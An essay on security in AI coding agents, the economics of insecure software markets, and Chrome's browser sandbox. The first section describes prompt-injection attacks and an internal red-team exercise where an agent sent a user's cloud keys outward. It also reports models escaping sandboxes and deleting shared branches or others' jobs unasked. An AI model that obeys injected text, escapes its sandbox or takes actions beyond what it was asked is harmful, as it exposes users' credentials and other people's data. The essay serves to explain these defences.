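# When security becomes a selling point in AI developer tools

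## What AI coding agents can do on a developer's machine, and what limits them

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model reads code, edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. A developer types a request in ordinary English, and the agent carries it out, often on the developer's own computer. This gives the agent a good deal of power over the computer, and vendors now advertise the controls that limit it.

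Earlier coding assistants only completed a line or proposed a function, and nothing happened until the developer accepted the text. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy, from 0 (autocomplete) to 5 (an agent that starts tasks on its own). The big change for security comes at level 3, where the agent begins to execute actions as well as propose them, so a flaw can directly affect the developer's machine. At level 4 the developer reviews only the finished result instead of approving each step, and by then a flaw may have reached shared systems. The levels describe a way of working, so the same agent may be at level 2 while its user approves every change and at level 4 when it runs unattended.

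### One task, step by step

According to Anthropic, when a developer asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the result of the previous one.

AI coding agents run a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's agent. The program on the developer's machine sends the model a long text containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the current folder and the developer's request. The model returns either a final answer or a "tool call", a structured request, such as to run a command and report the output. The model only produces text, so the program runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. This repeats, sometimes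 hundreds of times, until the model replies without a tool call.

A command from a coding agent runs with the developer's own rights unless something restricts it, and the operating system treats it like any other command from that person's account. Anthropic says Claude Code can use "any command you could run", which for a working developer often includes commands that read stored keys for cloud services, publish code to a shared repository or change a live database. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so the user can undo a bad edit, but those copies can't reverse a command's changes to a remote database or a running service.

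### Where the harm comes from

In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's engineers trace security risks to three sources: users, models and outside attackers.

An agent that follows its instructions exactly can still cause harm, either because the user intends it or because the user is careless. For example, a user whose release keeps failing an automated check might tell the agent to skip the check, and the fault it would have caught then reaches customers.

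A model can also take an action nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's engineers say that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, and they have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task.

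Outside attackers can attack the agent's software in the usual ways, but they can also use a newer method called prompt injection, in which they place text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow their instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives an everyday example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. For a coding agent, the hidden line might be in the introductory file of a project that a developer has downloaded. The attacker doesn't need access to the developer's computer because the agent that reads the line already has it.

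David C's title compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack known since the 1990s in which someone types text into a web form and a database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing commands and data to the database separately. Prompt injection is hard to fix because a language model has no equivalent separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, including both the developer's request and any file a stranger wrote. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to assume that someone will fool the model and to limit the consequences.

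### What each protection can guarantee

The oldest protection in these products is the approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's Manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions for operating a computer) or reach the network. The prompt gives users a chance to refuse, but they may not read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, and many are probably clicking through by habit. Users also have to understand the command. Anthropic judged that most Claude Code users could, since they are developers. It didn't assume this about users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, and had that agent run code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with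 its own operating system.

That is one form of sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and networks a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* separates the file limits from the network limits, and a sandbox usually needs both. A typical file limit lets a command write only inside the project folder. The sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code still allowed commands to read more widely, so a command might pick up a stored password, but the network limit kept the password from leaving the machine. The file limit also protects the network limit. Without the file limit, Anthropic warns, a command could widen its future access by writing to the agent's own settings file or to a program that runs later.

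A sandbox limits what a command can do without relying on anyone's judgement when the command runs. The University of Vermont's Claude Code documentation describes a boundary that the operating system's kernel enforces whatever the command does. The boundary holds whether the command came from a careless user, a model exceeding its instructions or an attacker. If the keys to a cloud account never enter the sandbox, nothing running there can leak them.

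This guarantee is strong but narrower than the word "sandbox" suggests. Everything inside the boundary remains exposed, including the project the agent is working on, and some of the agent's activity may fall outside the boundary. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's file-editing tools and locally installed connectors to other software run outside it. Bolin describes a similar limit in Codex, where tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions.

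Attackers can also exploit the connections an agent needs to work. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic's engineers concluded that allowing an address means allowing every function available there, and they changed the filter to accept only requests carrying the user's own session credentials.

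Model-level defences aim to change what the agent tries to do, rather than what it can access. Vendors train the model to ignore instructions that don't come from the user, and they add classifiers, which are models that label actions or text as acceptable or suspect. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes most of the approval decisions the user would otherwise make. As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attack. A separate check scans those files and pages for injected instructions.

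These defences can only lower the chance of a harmful action. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions. In most of the misses that engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reports much better results, including a test in which no prompt injection succeeded, but it still tells users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Attackers can also write new attacks that the tests did not cover.

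In an exercise inside Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud keys to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the attack.

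Sandboxes do not make the other defences unnecessary. Deleting a shared branch and publishing a day's work can use the same server and the same credentials, so a sandbox that permits one may well permit the other. Telling them apart requires judging what the user meant, which only a person or a model can do. Still, Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and found that most proposed defences rely on model judgement, and they list enforceable limits on an agent's authority among the unsolved research problems.

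Managed settings are settings that a company's administrators impose and individual developers cannot weaken. They control who can remove existing barriers but add no new ones. At OpenAI, administrators let staff use Codex only in its sandboxed modes, block certain internet destinations and require approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026). An employer that wants a firm limit needs to know which kinds of rule users can loosen. According to the University of Vermont's account of Claude Code, a user cannot reverse an administrator's ban on the agent's built-in file tools opening a given path. However, the sandbox's own file rules combine the administrator's entries with the user's, so a user can widen what a shell command may read.

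### Defaults, and the people they affect

The default settings of the leading products differ more than their feature lists suggest. Claude Code now starts ordinary terminal sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic, but its documentation lists the sandbox as off by default. As of June 2026, Codex's local agent started inside a sandbox, usually with writing confined to the project folder and no network access, and asked the user before going further, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. GitHub (2026) released a preview of local sandboxes for Copilot that month, which users had to switch on with a command. Claude Code and Codex both offered sandboxing and review by a model, but a developer who accepted the defaults got a hard boundary from Codex and a model's judgement from Claude Code.

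The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code cannot start if a required component is missing. By default, the program then runs commands without the sandbox. A developer who has turned the sandbox on has to change another setting to make the program stop instead.

Few developers are likely to work through all of this. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them code with an AI assistant. None put security requirements in their first prompts, even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. Some had begun restricting their agents' permissions, but on their own, without guidance from their employers. The study was small and focused more on the security of the code than on the agent's settings. Still, it suggests that knowing about a risk does not reliably lead developers to act on it, which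 makes the vendor's choice of default more important.

The vendor builds the protections and sets their defaults. The developer gets the benefit of a fast agent and puts up with the interruptions. The employer often pays for the product, owns much of the code and the credentials the agent can reach, and can impose managed settings. Outsiders whose systems or data the agent can touch, such as customers in a company's database, choose neither the product nor its settings. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else.

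Developers notice immediately when a sandbox reduces interruptions, but they have a much harder time telling whether a classifier would stop a rare attack. A protection that mainly benefits people other than the customer may also be worth little to the customer. Which of these protections will vendors supply because customers want them?

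## Why software buyers rarely paid for security: the economics up to 2008

By 2008, researchers had an explanation for why insecure software kept succeeding in the market, even though vendors knew how to make safer products and customers presumably wanted them. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, blamed bad incentives at least as much as bad engineering. He and Tyler Moore developed the argument in two surveys, a short one in *Science* in 2006 (*The Economics of Information Security*) and a longer one with nearly the same title. They gave three main causes: buyers can't tell secure software from insecure, much of the harm falls on other people, and vendors are racing for market share.

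### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

The argument about buyers started with Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, which assumed that the owner of a used car gradually learns whether it is good or a "lemon", while a buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

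In Akerlof's model, this problem can stop trade entirely. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to be sold. At a price p, however, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The cars on offer therefore have qualities between 0 and p, with an average of p/2. A buyer values the average car on offer at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at any price, so nobody buys a car.

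Anderson retold the story with simpler numbers. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers first offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. He wrote that security engineers often complained about the same pressure on price and quality in the products they had to buy.

A lemons market is one in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so good products cannot earn back their higher cost. In software the whole market rarely disappears, because people buy a word processor or an operating system for reasons other than security, but they stop paying extra for a more secure one.

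In *A Security Market for Lemons*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2007) described the Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker claimed it erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at Tweakers.net found that the stick had no such feature and didn't even encrypt the data. Schneier admitted he couldn't tell whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better, since all the makers named the same encryption algorithms and made the same claims. He thought the firewall market had suffered from the same problem. More than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the winners were the ones that were easy to set up and didn't annoy people too much. Schneier gave no measurements of how secure the losers were, so this is an expert's impression, but it is what one would expect if customers could judge convenience but not security.

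### Harm that falls on someone else

Even a buyer who can judge security perfectly may not want to pay for it. In early 2000 attackers took over poorly protected computers on university networks and used them to shut down Yahoo and other large websites. The economist Hal Varian pointed out in *Managing Online Security Risks* (2000) that this was a nuisance for the universities, but most of the cost fell on Yahoo and the other targets. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is neither buyer nor seller. Anderson illustrated Varian's point by saying that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

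One person's security can also benefit others. Anderson and Moore's longer survey cites a study of Lojack, an anti-theft system for cars. Once enough car owners in a city had installed it, theft fell sharply because trading in stolen cars had become too risky. But car owners have little reason to consider their neighbours' benefit when deciding whether to buy it.

American banks spent less on security than British banks and suffered less card fraud. They also had more reason to prevent it. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson and Moore think British bank staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Other differences between the two countries may also have played a part.

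### The race for market share

Vendors also had a reason to put security off. A program becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The first copy may cost millions to produce and the next almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to leave. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so vendors gain a great deal by arriving early. Anderson therefore thought it was perfectly rational to take the attitude people attributed to Microsoft, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

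The race also influenced which security features vendors left out. An operating system needs outside developers to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had controls on what a program could reach, but most applications ran with administrator rights, which made the controls largely irrelevant. In *Security Economics*, a look back at the field's first decade, Anderson (2012) summed up the argument that Microsoft made such choices because it had to please developers at least as much as users to beat its rivals, not because its engineers were careless.

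A vendor that already dominates its market may add plenty of security, sometimes for its own benefit. Anderson heard from a chip supplier that some printer makers had begun using cryptography to recognise their own toner cartridges. If a customer put in a competitor's cartridge, the printer quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300.

Competition sometimes helped security. In an analysis described in Anderson and Moore's longer survey, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that competition between vendors sped up patch releases. In two of the three strategies they studied, competition had a larger effect than the threat that someone would publish the flaw. This may be partly because customers can easily see whether a patch is out.

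### An illustrative example

An example with invented numbers helps separate the information problem from the externality problem. A vendor is deciding whether to add isolation, such as a sandbox, to its product. All amounts are per seat, meaning per user the customer pays for.

| | Cost to the vendor | Losses the buyer avoids | Losses outsiders avoid | Developer time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
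| Step 1 | $3 | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| Step 2 | $6 | $5 | $3 | $0 |
| Step 3 | $6 | $5 | $3 | $10 |

In step 1, isolation costs the vendor $3 and saves the buyer $5. If buyers could check for it, the two sides would agree on a price between $3 and $5. Suppose buyers can't check, and only a share q of the vendors who claim to have isolation are telling the truth. A buyer then expects to save 5q dollars and will pay no more than that. An honest vendor has to recover its $3, so it survives only if 5q is at least 3, or q is at least 0.6.

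If 70% of the claims are true, buyers pay up to $3.50 per seat. An honest vendor makes 50 cents, while a dishonest one that built nothing keeps all $3.50, which attracts more dishonest vendors. Once only 50% of the claims are true, buyers pay at most $2.50 and an honest vendor loses 50 cents per seat. Honest vendors then stop offering isolation, and both q and the amount buyers will pay fall to zero.

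In step 2, isolation costs $6. It saves the buyer $5 and saves outsiders, such as the people listed in the buyer's database, another $3. The total saving of $8 exceeds the cost, but the buyer won't spend $6 to save $5. More information about the product, even from a perfect test, wouldn't change that decision.

In step 3, the costs and security benefits are the same, but isolation also saves the buyer's developers $10 of working time, perhaps because they no longer have to approve every action. Developers notice the savings within days. A buyer who places no value on the vendor's security will still pay up to $10 for isolation that costs $6. Outsiders also get their $3 benefit, even though neither the buyer nor the vendor considered them.

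Better information can therefore fix the failure in step 1 but not the one in step 2, while a private benefit that the buyer can see may overcome both. But suppose the vendor could save developers the same $10 with a flimsy barrier that costs $2 and stops no attacks. If both barriers were sold at cost, a buyer who could judge security would still prefer the strong one, which is worth $15 and costs $6, a gain of $9 compared with $8 for the flimsy one. A buyer who can't judge security sees two products that save the same amount of time, one of them $4 cheaper. The time saved is enough to sell some kind of isolation, but the buyer may choose the flimsy kind.

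### The remedies people proposed

Most of the remedies were meant to give buyers better information. Akerlof had already listed several that exist in other markets, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. Many of these work as signals, which are observable acts or certificates that are easier for good sellers to provide than for bad ones, so buyers can use them to tell the two apart. In the economist Michael Spence's original example, an employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as capable people find the degree easier to get. The security specialist Adam Shostack looked for equivalents in software. He suggested that vendors might pay a respected expert to attack the product, or publish the results of an automatic scan of its source code.

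A warranty is the clearest example of a signal. One reader of Schneier's essay proposed that the maker of a secure memory stick promise $10,000 to any owner who had data stolen from it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that thieves get data from one in 10,000 good sticks and one in 100 bad ones. The promise then costs the good maker about $1 a stick and the bad maker $100, so only the good maker can afford it.

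Software vendors generally disclaimed liability instead of offering warranties. Shostack mentions licences that did so even for flaws the vendor knew about and hadn't fixed. He counted these disclaimers as a signal too, though a bad one that few customers noticed in the legal language. Even a conscientious vendor had reason to be wary of offering a warranty, because it would have to distinguish faulty products from careless owners, and a single flaw could bring claims from every customer at once. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made vendors carry such risks.

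Reviews worked well against the Secustick, a simple product that its maker seems to have withdrawn from sale. Complicated products were harder to review. Schneier complained that firewall reviews tended to measure things like packets per second because they were easy to test, and that by the time anyone had tested a complicated product properly, the vendor had released a new version. Official certificates were less reliable because vendors could shop around for a lenient evaluator.

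A more inventive idea was an open market in software flaws, where prices would let buyers compare programs. The more it costs to find an unknown flaw in a program, the more secure the program presumably is. By 2006 two firms, iDefense and Tipping Point, were openly paying for flaws, but they didn't publish their prices, so buyers couldn't compare them. Anderson and Moore also saw that such a firm had an incentive to leak flaws, since leaks that harmed non-subscribers could make its subscriptions more valuable.

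Rainer Böhme, a security economist, suggested issuing contracts in pairs instead. One pays out if nobody finds a flaw in a program by a certain date, and the other pays out if somebody does. If the second contract pays $100 and trades at $30, traders put the chance of a discovery at roughly 30%. That figure would partly reflect how many people were looking. Critics also worried that all these markets would pay people to find flaws that might otherwise have stayed unknown.

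Others hoped insurance would help. If insurers charged less to companies with safer systems, finance departments could see the savings from security. Over the years, insurers would also collect data on which precautions worked. But the market stayed small. Anderson and Moore report that Böhme and Gaurav Kataria attributed part of the problem to connected risks. A careful company can suffer from the failures of others on the same network, and one computer worm can hit thousands of policyholders at once, whereas insurers want claims to arrive separately.

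In his 2012 retrospective, Anderson thought breach disclosure laws had helped. A company that loses the data of 5 million customers and has to write to all of them faces a bill large enough to interest insurers. These laws also make the company bear a little of the harm to outsiders. Unless the company bears some of that harm, insurance covers only the policyholder's own losses, and the buyer in step 2 still declines.

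### Is software really a lemons market?

In August 2007 a contributor to a cryptography mailing list objected to the comparison with used cars, arguing that each used car is unique, while security products are more like other retail goods, whose strengths and weaknesses consumers can learn about before buying. One could add that every copy of a program is the same, so a single good review can serve millions of buyers, while a mechanic's inspection covers only one car.

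Jerry Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, replied that people can also find out about used cars, by paying an independent mechanic or looking up a car's history online, but enough people don't bother that it shapes the whole market. He found that security products varied in how well buyers could judge them. Reviewers can test antivirus software against known viruses, and he thought the leading products were all reasonable. He had never seen a meaningful test of encryption software outside the specialist literature. Intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, were black boxes that companies bought on the vendor's reputation. The objection therefore seems right about some features but not others, depending on how much it costs an outsider to run a convincing test.

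A reader of Schneier's essay argued that selling a lemon should ruin a software vendor's reputation, because the vendor, unlike someone selling a used car, wants the same customers to buy the next version. Akerlof made a similar point about brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. But customers can retaliate only if they find out they have a lemon. A weak product may go years without an attack, and a victim may never learn which product failed. Even customers who do find out may stay, because leaving a dominant supplier is expensive. Reputation therefore probably gives vendors more reason to fix crashes and add missing features than to improve security.

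In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Ian Grigg (2008) challenged the lemons model's assumption that sellers know the quality of what they sell. He doubted that security vendors do. You can test a gate by kicking it, but a realistic test of a burglar alarm needs a burglar, and even then the next burglar will look for whatever gap the first one missed. If neither buyers nor sellers know enough, Grigg argued, security is a market for "silver bullets" rather than lemons. Customers in such a market buy whatever protects them from blame. A company that suffers a breach while using the same products as its competitors is hard to single out for blame, so firms settle on a common set of "best practices" and have little reason to leave it, even for something better.

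Anderson and Moore had already partly made this argument in their longer survey, where they called security in some cases "even worse than a lemons market" because the vendor doesn't know how secure its own software is. But Shostack made a good case that vendors do know something useful. They may be unable to calculate the chance of a breach, but they know how much effort went into design and testing, whether their engineers are complaining, and whether security bug reports are coming in. A customer who has just picked up a data sheet at a trade show knows none of this. Grigg conceded in his notes that the seller appears to have an advantage, though he thought vendors needed to know only enough to make the sale.

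Akerlof's paper also covers the case Grigg proposes, in which buyers and sellers are equally ignorant. The average car in Akerlof's model has a quality of 1. Owners who can't tell their cars apart will sell for 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5, so trade resumes. Companies were spending billions of dollars a year on security products they couldn't evaluate, which fits this case better than the lemons model.

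The vendor's problem remains even if neither side can judge a product's security. The quality of a used car is already fixed, but a software vendor chooses how much to spend on security. If every product sells for the price of an average one, a vendor that spends an extra $3 a seat gets almost none of it back. Under either theory, vendors aren't rewarded for security that customers can't see. The theories differ more on what to do about it. Making vendors disclose how secure their products are may be enough if they already know. Otherwise someone has to find out first, and Grigg suggested publicising breaches and paying people who break into products.

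### Five questions for the later cases

These arguments raise five questions about any security feature, which the rest of the history, from browsers to coding agents, may help answer.

1. Can the buyer check it? The buyer need not be an expert, as long as somebody competent can test the feature cheaply and has a reason to publish an honest result.
2. Who bears the harm when it is missing or fails? It may be the buyer, the vendor or an outsider, and a buyer will mostly pay to avoid the first kind of harm.
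3. What does it cost or save the user? The price is only part of this. Delays, interruptions and programs that stop working are costs too, and users feel them every day, while they may never see an attack.
4. Who can deploy it? In 2006 more secure versions existed of the systems that look up internet addresses and route traffic, but getting them adopted was hard, because a network that moved first might gain little until others followed. SSH and IPsec, two ways of securing connections between computers, spread because a single company could install them and benefit at once. Anderson and Moore compare them to fax machines, which companies first bought to connect their own offices.
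5. Is it on by default? Leichter thought many people ran whatever antivirus program came with their computer. For the European Union's network security agency, Anderson, Böhme and colleagues (2008), in *Security Economics and European Policy*, looked for remedies to market failures in security, and one proposal was that equipment connected to a network should be secure by default. A default setting hands the decision to the vendor, which then has to weigh the protection against the complaints and support calls it may cause.

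## Browser sandboxes, 2006 to 2016

Google released Chrome in September 2008 with a sandbox switched on for everyone, and by May 2012 it was the most used browser in the world. Its speed and stability probably attracted more users than its security did. The design that contained attacks also stopped one broken page from crashing all the others.

### What one bug was worth

Most browsers in 2008 still had the structure of NCSA Mosaic, a browser from 1993. Everything ran in a single process, the operating system's unit for a running program with its own memory and permissions. That process interpreted pages written by strangers, and it could also open any file the user could. Interpreting pages is complicated, and browsers had bugs. A malformed image, for example, might make the browser write past the end of the memory it had set aside. An attacker could craft an image that used such a bug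 to run their own code, usually with all the user's permissions.

Such attacks were cheap for anyone who knew of an unpatched flaw. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, their 2008 paper on Chrome's design, Barth, Jackson and Reis put the cost of a web address, a certificate and a server at about $5. An earlier study had drawn a quarter of a million visitors to a site for about $50. The attacker could then copy files, record what the user typed into other programs, or install software that kept running after the browser closed. Some of that software added the computer to a network of hijacked machines, like the ones that shut down Yahoo in 2000. The attacks therefore harmed outsiders as well as the user, who had plenty to lose.

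### How Chrome's sandbox works

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, split the browser into two parts that ran in separate processes. The "browser kernel" had the user's full rights and managed windows, saved passwords and network connections. The "rendering engine" turned a page's code into a picture and ran inside a sandbox. Roughly speaking, each tab had its own copy of the engine.

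When a user opens a page, the browser kernel fetches it and passes it to a rendering engine without interpreting the contents. The engine works out the layout, runs the page's programs and draws the result in memory, and the kernel copies the finished picture to the screen. If the page needs another image, the engine has to request it through the kernel, which accepts ordinary web addresses but normally refuses addresses that point to files on the user's disk. The kernel also downloads the small icon beside a site's name, but sends it to an engine for decoding because image decoders had a history of flaws.

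Chrome relied on Windows to enforce the boundary around its rendering engine. Every Windows process carries an access token, which Google's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) compares to an ID card. Windows checks the token whenever the process tries to open a file or another protected resource. Chrome stripped the engine's token of its privileges and added a second check against a list containing only a "null" user, who has no permission to open anything. Because both checks had to succeed, Windows refused the engine's requests to open these resources, even if an attacker had taken over the engine. The gaps included USB sticks in an old format that had no file permissions for Windows to check.

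Some pages need a file from the user's disk, for instance to attach it to an email. Chrome's kernel displayed the usual window for choosing a file and treated the choice as permission to upload that file. Users had no separate approval prompt to answer, and a hijacked engine couldn't upload a file they had never picked.

To estimate how much the sandbox would help, Barth and colleagues took the flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and worked out which part of Chromium each would have been in.

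| Where the flaw would have been | All flaws | Flaws that let an attacker run any code |
|---|---|---|
| Rendering engine | 87 | 38 |
| Browser kernel | 33 | 11 |
| Could not classify | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 129 | 54 |

Of the 54 most serious flaws, 38 (70.4%) were in the rendering engine, and the sandbox would have mitigated them. More sandboxing would have added little, because eight of the 11 serious flaws in the browser's kernel came from passing unchecked input to the operating system, and a browser must pass input to the operating system at some point.

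These figures are a reasonable guide to the design, but they don't measure how many attacks it stopped. The three researchers worked for Google at the time, and they acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure. One Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs, while makers of closed-source browsers didn't have to list flaws they found themselves. The method also assumes that the sandbox works. The sample consisted of browser flaws, so it provided little evidence about separate add-on programs such as Adobe's Flash Player, which attackers could also use.

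One bug did provide a small real test of the sandbox. After building it but before releasing Chrome, the team learned that the engine mishandled a feature of XML, a format for structured documents. A malicious page could exploit this to request data it was not allowed to see. When the researchers tried the attack, the kernel blocked requests for files on the disk but carried out requests to other web sites.

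### What Google gave up for compatibility

Chrome's designers wanted existing web sites to work without changes. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) argues that people are unlikely to use a browser that can't show their favourite sites, so they won't benefit from its security. Chromium passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests from WebKit, the open-source project that supplied its rendering engine. The team blamed the failures on unfinished details rather than the sandbox. They also checked the 500 most popular sites by hand and fixed whatever didn't work.

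Plug-ins were the biggest concession in Chrome's sandbox. A plug-in is a program from another company that runs as part of the browser, and in 2008 people needed Flash to watch YouTube. Flash was designed to access the webcam, the microphone and the disk, so by default Chrome ran plug-ins outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. An experimental option ran them inside it, but this could make them unstable or stop them from updating themselves. Google needed Adobe's help to sandbox Flash properly, though it could sandbox its own engine alone.

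Chrome also didn't protect web sites from one another, so it protected the files on a user's computer much better than it protected the user's email account. An attacker who took over a rendering engine could obtain the user's cookies for every site, and cookies often keep a person logged in. Some experimental browsers separated sites more strictly, but they broke features that popular sites relied on.

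### What sold Chrome

In one sentence of the launch announcement, *A fresh take on the browser*, Pichai and Upson (2008) wrote that keeping each tab in its own "sandbox" stopped one tab from crashing another and gave better protection from "rogue sites". They then turned to speed and a new JavaScript engine. The press release, reprinted in CreativePro's *Google Chrome*, also promised "enhanced stability and security" but used a crashing tab to explain the benefit.

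Running a browser's tabs in separate processes protects against crashes even if each process keeps the user's full rights, but protection against attacks depends on taking those rights away. Reis and Gribble (2009), in *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures*, justified Chromium's separate processes by their effect on crashes, memory management and speed, and left security improvements for future work. Once Google had built separate processes, restricting the rights of each one was presumably a smaller step.

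Users could see the first benefit for themselves. Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft employee, tried Chrome and a test version of Internet Explorer 8 in September 2008, and was pleased that he now had two browsers in which one bad tab wouldn't crash the others (Hanselman 2008). Chrome protected users far better against an attacker, because Internet Explorer's sandbox still let a hijacked browser read the user's files. As in the invented example of isolation that saves time, a customer who judged by crashes alone had little reason to prefer the stronger barrier.

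Separate processes also used more memory, but Google (2008) defended this as a good trade. Chrome's speed probably helped people accept it. In his retrospective *Google Chrome at 17*, Addy Osmani, who worked on the browser, listed speed, security, stability and simplicity as its four principles, but also repeated the team's saying that "Chrome has always been about speed".

Market shares fit the view that fear of attacks didn't drive people to Chrome, though they can't prove it. StatCounter's *Chrome Breaks 20% Globally in June* (2011) reports that Chrome's share of worldwide use rose from 2.8% in June 2009, nine months after its launch, to 20.7% two years later. Over the same period Internet Explorer fell from 59% to 44%, while Firefox slipped only from 30% to 28%. If fear of attacks had driven the switch, Firefox should have lost a lot of share, since it had no sandbox for web pages, but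 Internet Explorer lost far more despite having a partial one.

Market share is only a rough guide to whether sandboxing attracted users. Internet Explorer's sandbox needed Windows Vista or later, so the many people still on Windows XP didn't have it. Google promoted Chrome heavily, including on its search page, and from March 2010 Microsoft had to show European Windows users a screen offering rival browsers. Estimates of market share also varied. Fortune's *Chrome explodes at the expense of IE* (2010) reported that in September 2010 StatCounter put Internet Explorer just below 50%, while NetApplications put it near 60%. StatCounter (2012) had Chrome ahead of Internet Explorer by 32.43% to 32.12% in May 2012, but it counted page views rather than people. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of security on these figures, though it may have had some.

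People who chose Chrome because pages loaded quickly also got its sandbox and security fixes, whether or not they valued them. The browser was free, and the sandbox was on by default from the first release. Chrome checked for a new version every five hours, installed it in the background and switched to it when the user next opened the browser.

### Could anyone check the sandbox?

Ordinary users couldn't test a sandbox, but from 2007 skilled attackers did so publicly at Pwn2Own, a yearly contest in Vancouver. Contestants tried to take over a computer with an attack its makers hadn't seen, and the winner kept the computer and collected a cash prize. TippingPoint, one of the firms already buying software flaws, organised the contest.

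In 2009 a contestant known as Nils broke Internet Explorer 8, Safari and Firefox, while Chrome survived, according to Linux Magazine's *Insecure Candidates*. Charlie Miller, who also broke Safari that year, had found a flaw in Chrome but couldn't exploit it. In an interview reported by OSNews, he explained that an attacker needed one bug to get into Chrome and a second to get out of the sandbox. His account was a good signal of Chrome's security because he earned his living by breaking software.

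But a browser may have gone unbroken only because nobody had enough reason to attack it. Nils won $5,000 for each browser, while Miller thought the Internet Explorer attack alone could have sold for at least $50,000, so the best attackers might have earned more by not competing. In *Pwnium* (2012), which announced Google's own contest, Chrome's security team said that receiving no attacks made it harder to learn and improve. The team offered up to $1 million in total, with $60,000 for each attack that used only bugs in Chrome. It had withdrawn from sponsoring Pwn2Own because that year's rules let contestants keep some of their bugs secret from the vendor.

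Evans and McCoy (2012) reported in *Pwnium* that Google paid two people $60,000 each for submitting browser flaws and sent users a fix less than 24 hours after each submission. By then Google's wider bug bounty programme, which paid for reported flaws, had paid out more than half a million dollars. Bounties gave outsiders a reason to look for flaws and gave Google a chance to fix them. But users could learn less from them about the strength of the sandbox, because a large total could mean either many flaws or generous payments.

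The French security company VUPEN also hacked Chrome that week, at Pwn2Own. VUPEN's head, Chaouki Bekrar, said the team had spent about six weeks on the attack and had picked Chrome because headlines the year before said nobody could hack it, according to iTnews' *Chrome cracked at Pwn2Own*. News of the contest had evidently reached people outside the security field. Bekrar still called Chrome's sandbox "the most secure sandbox out there", according to Datamation's *Google Chrome the First Browser Hacked at Pwn2Own 2012* (2012), though this praise also made his own team look good.

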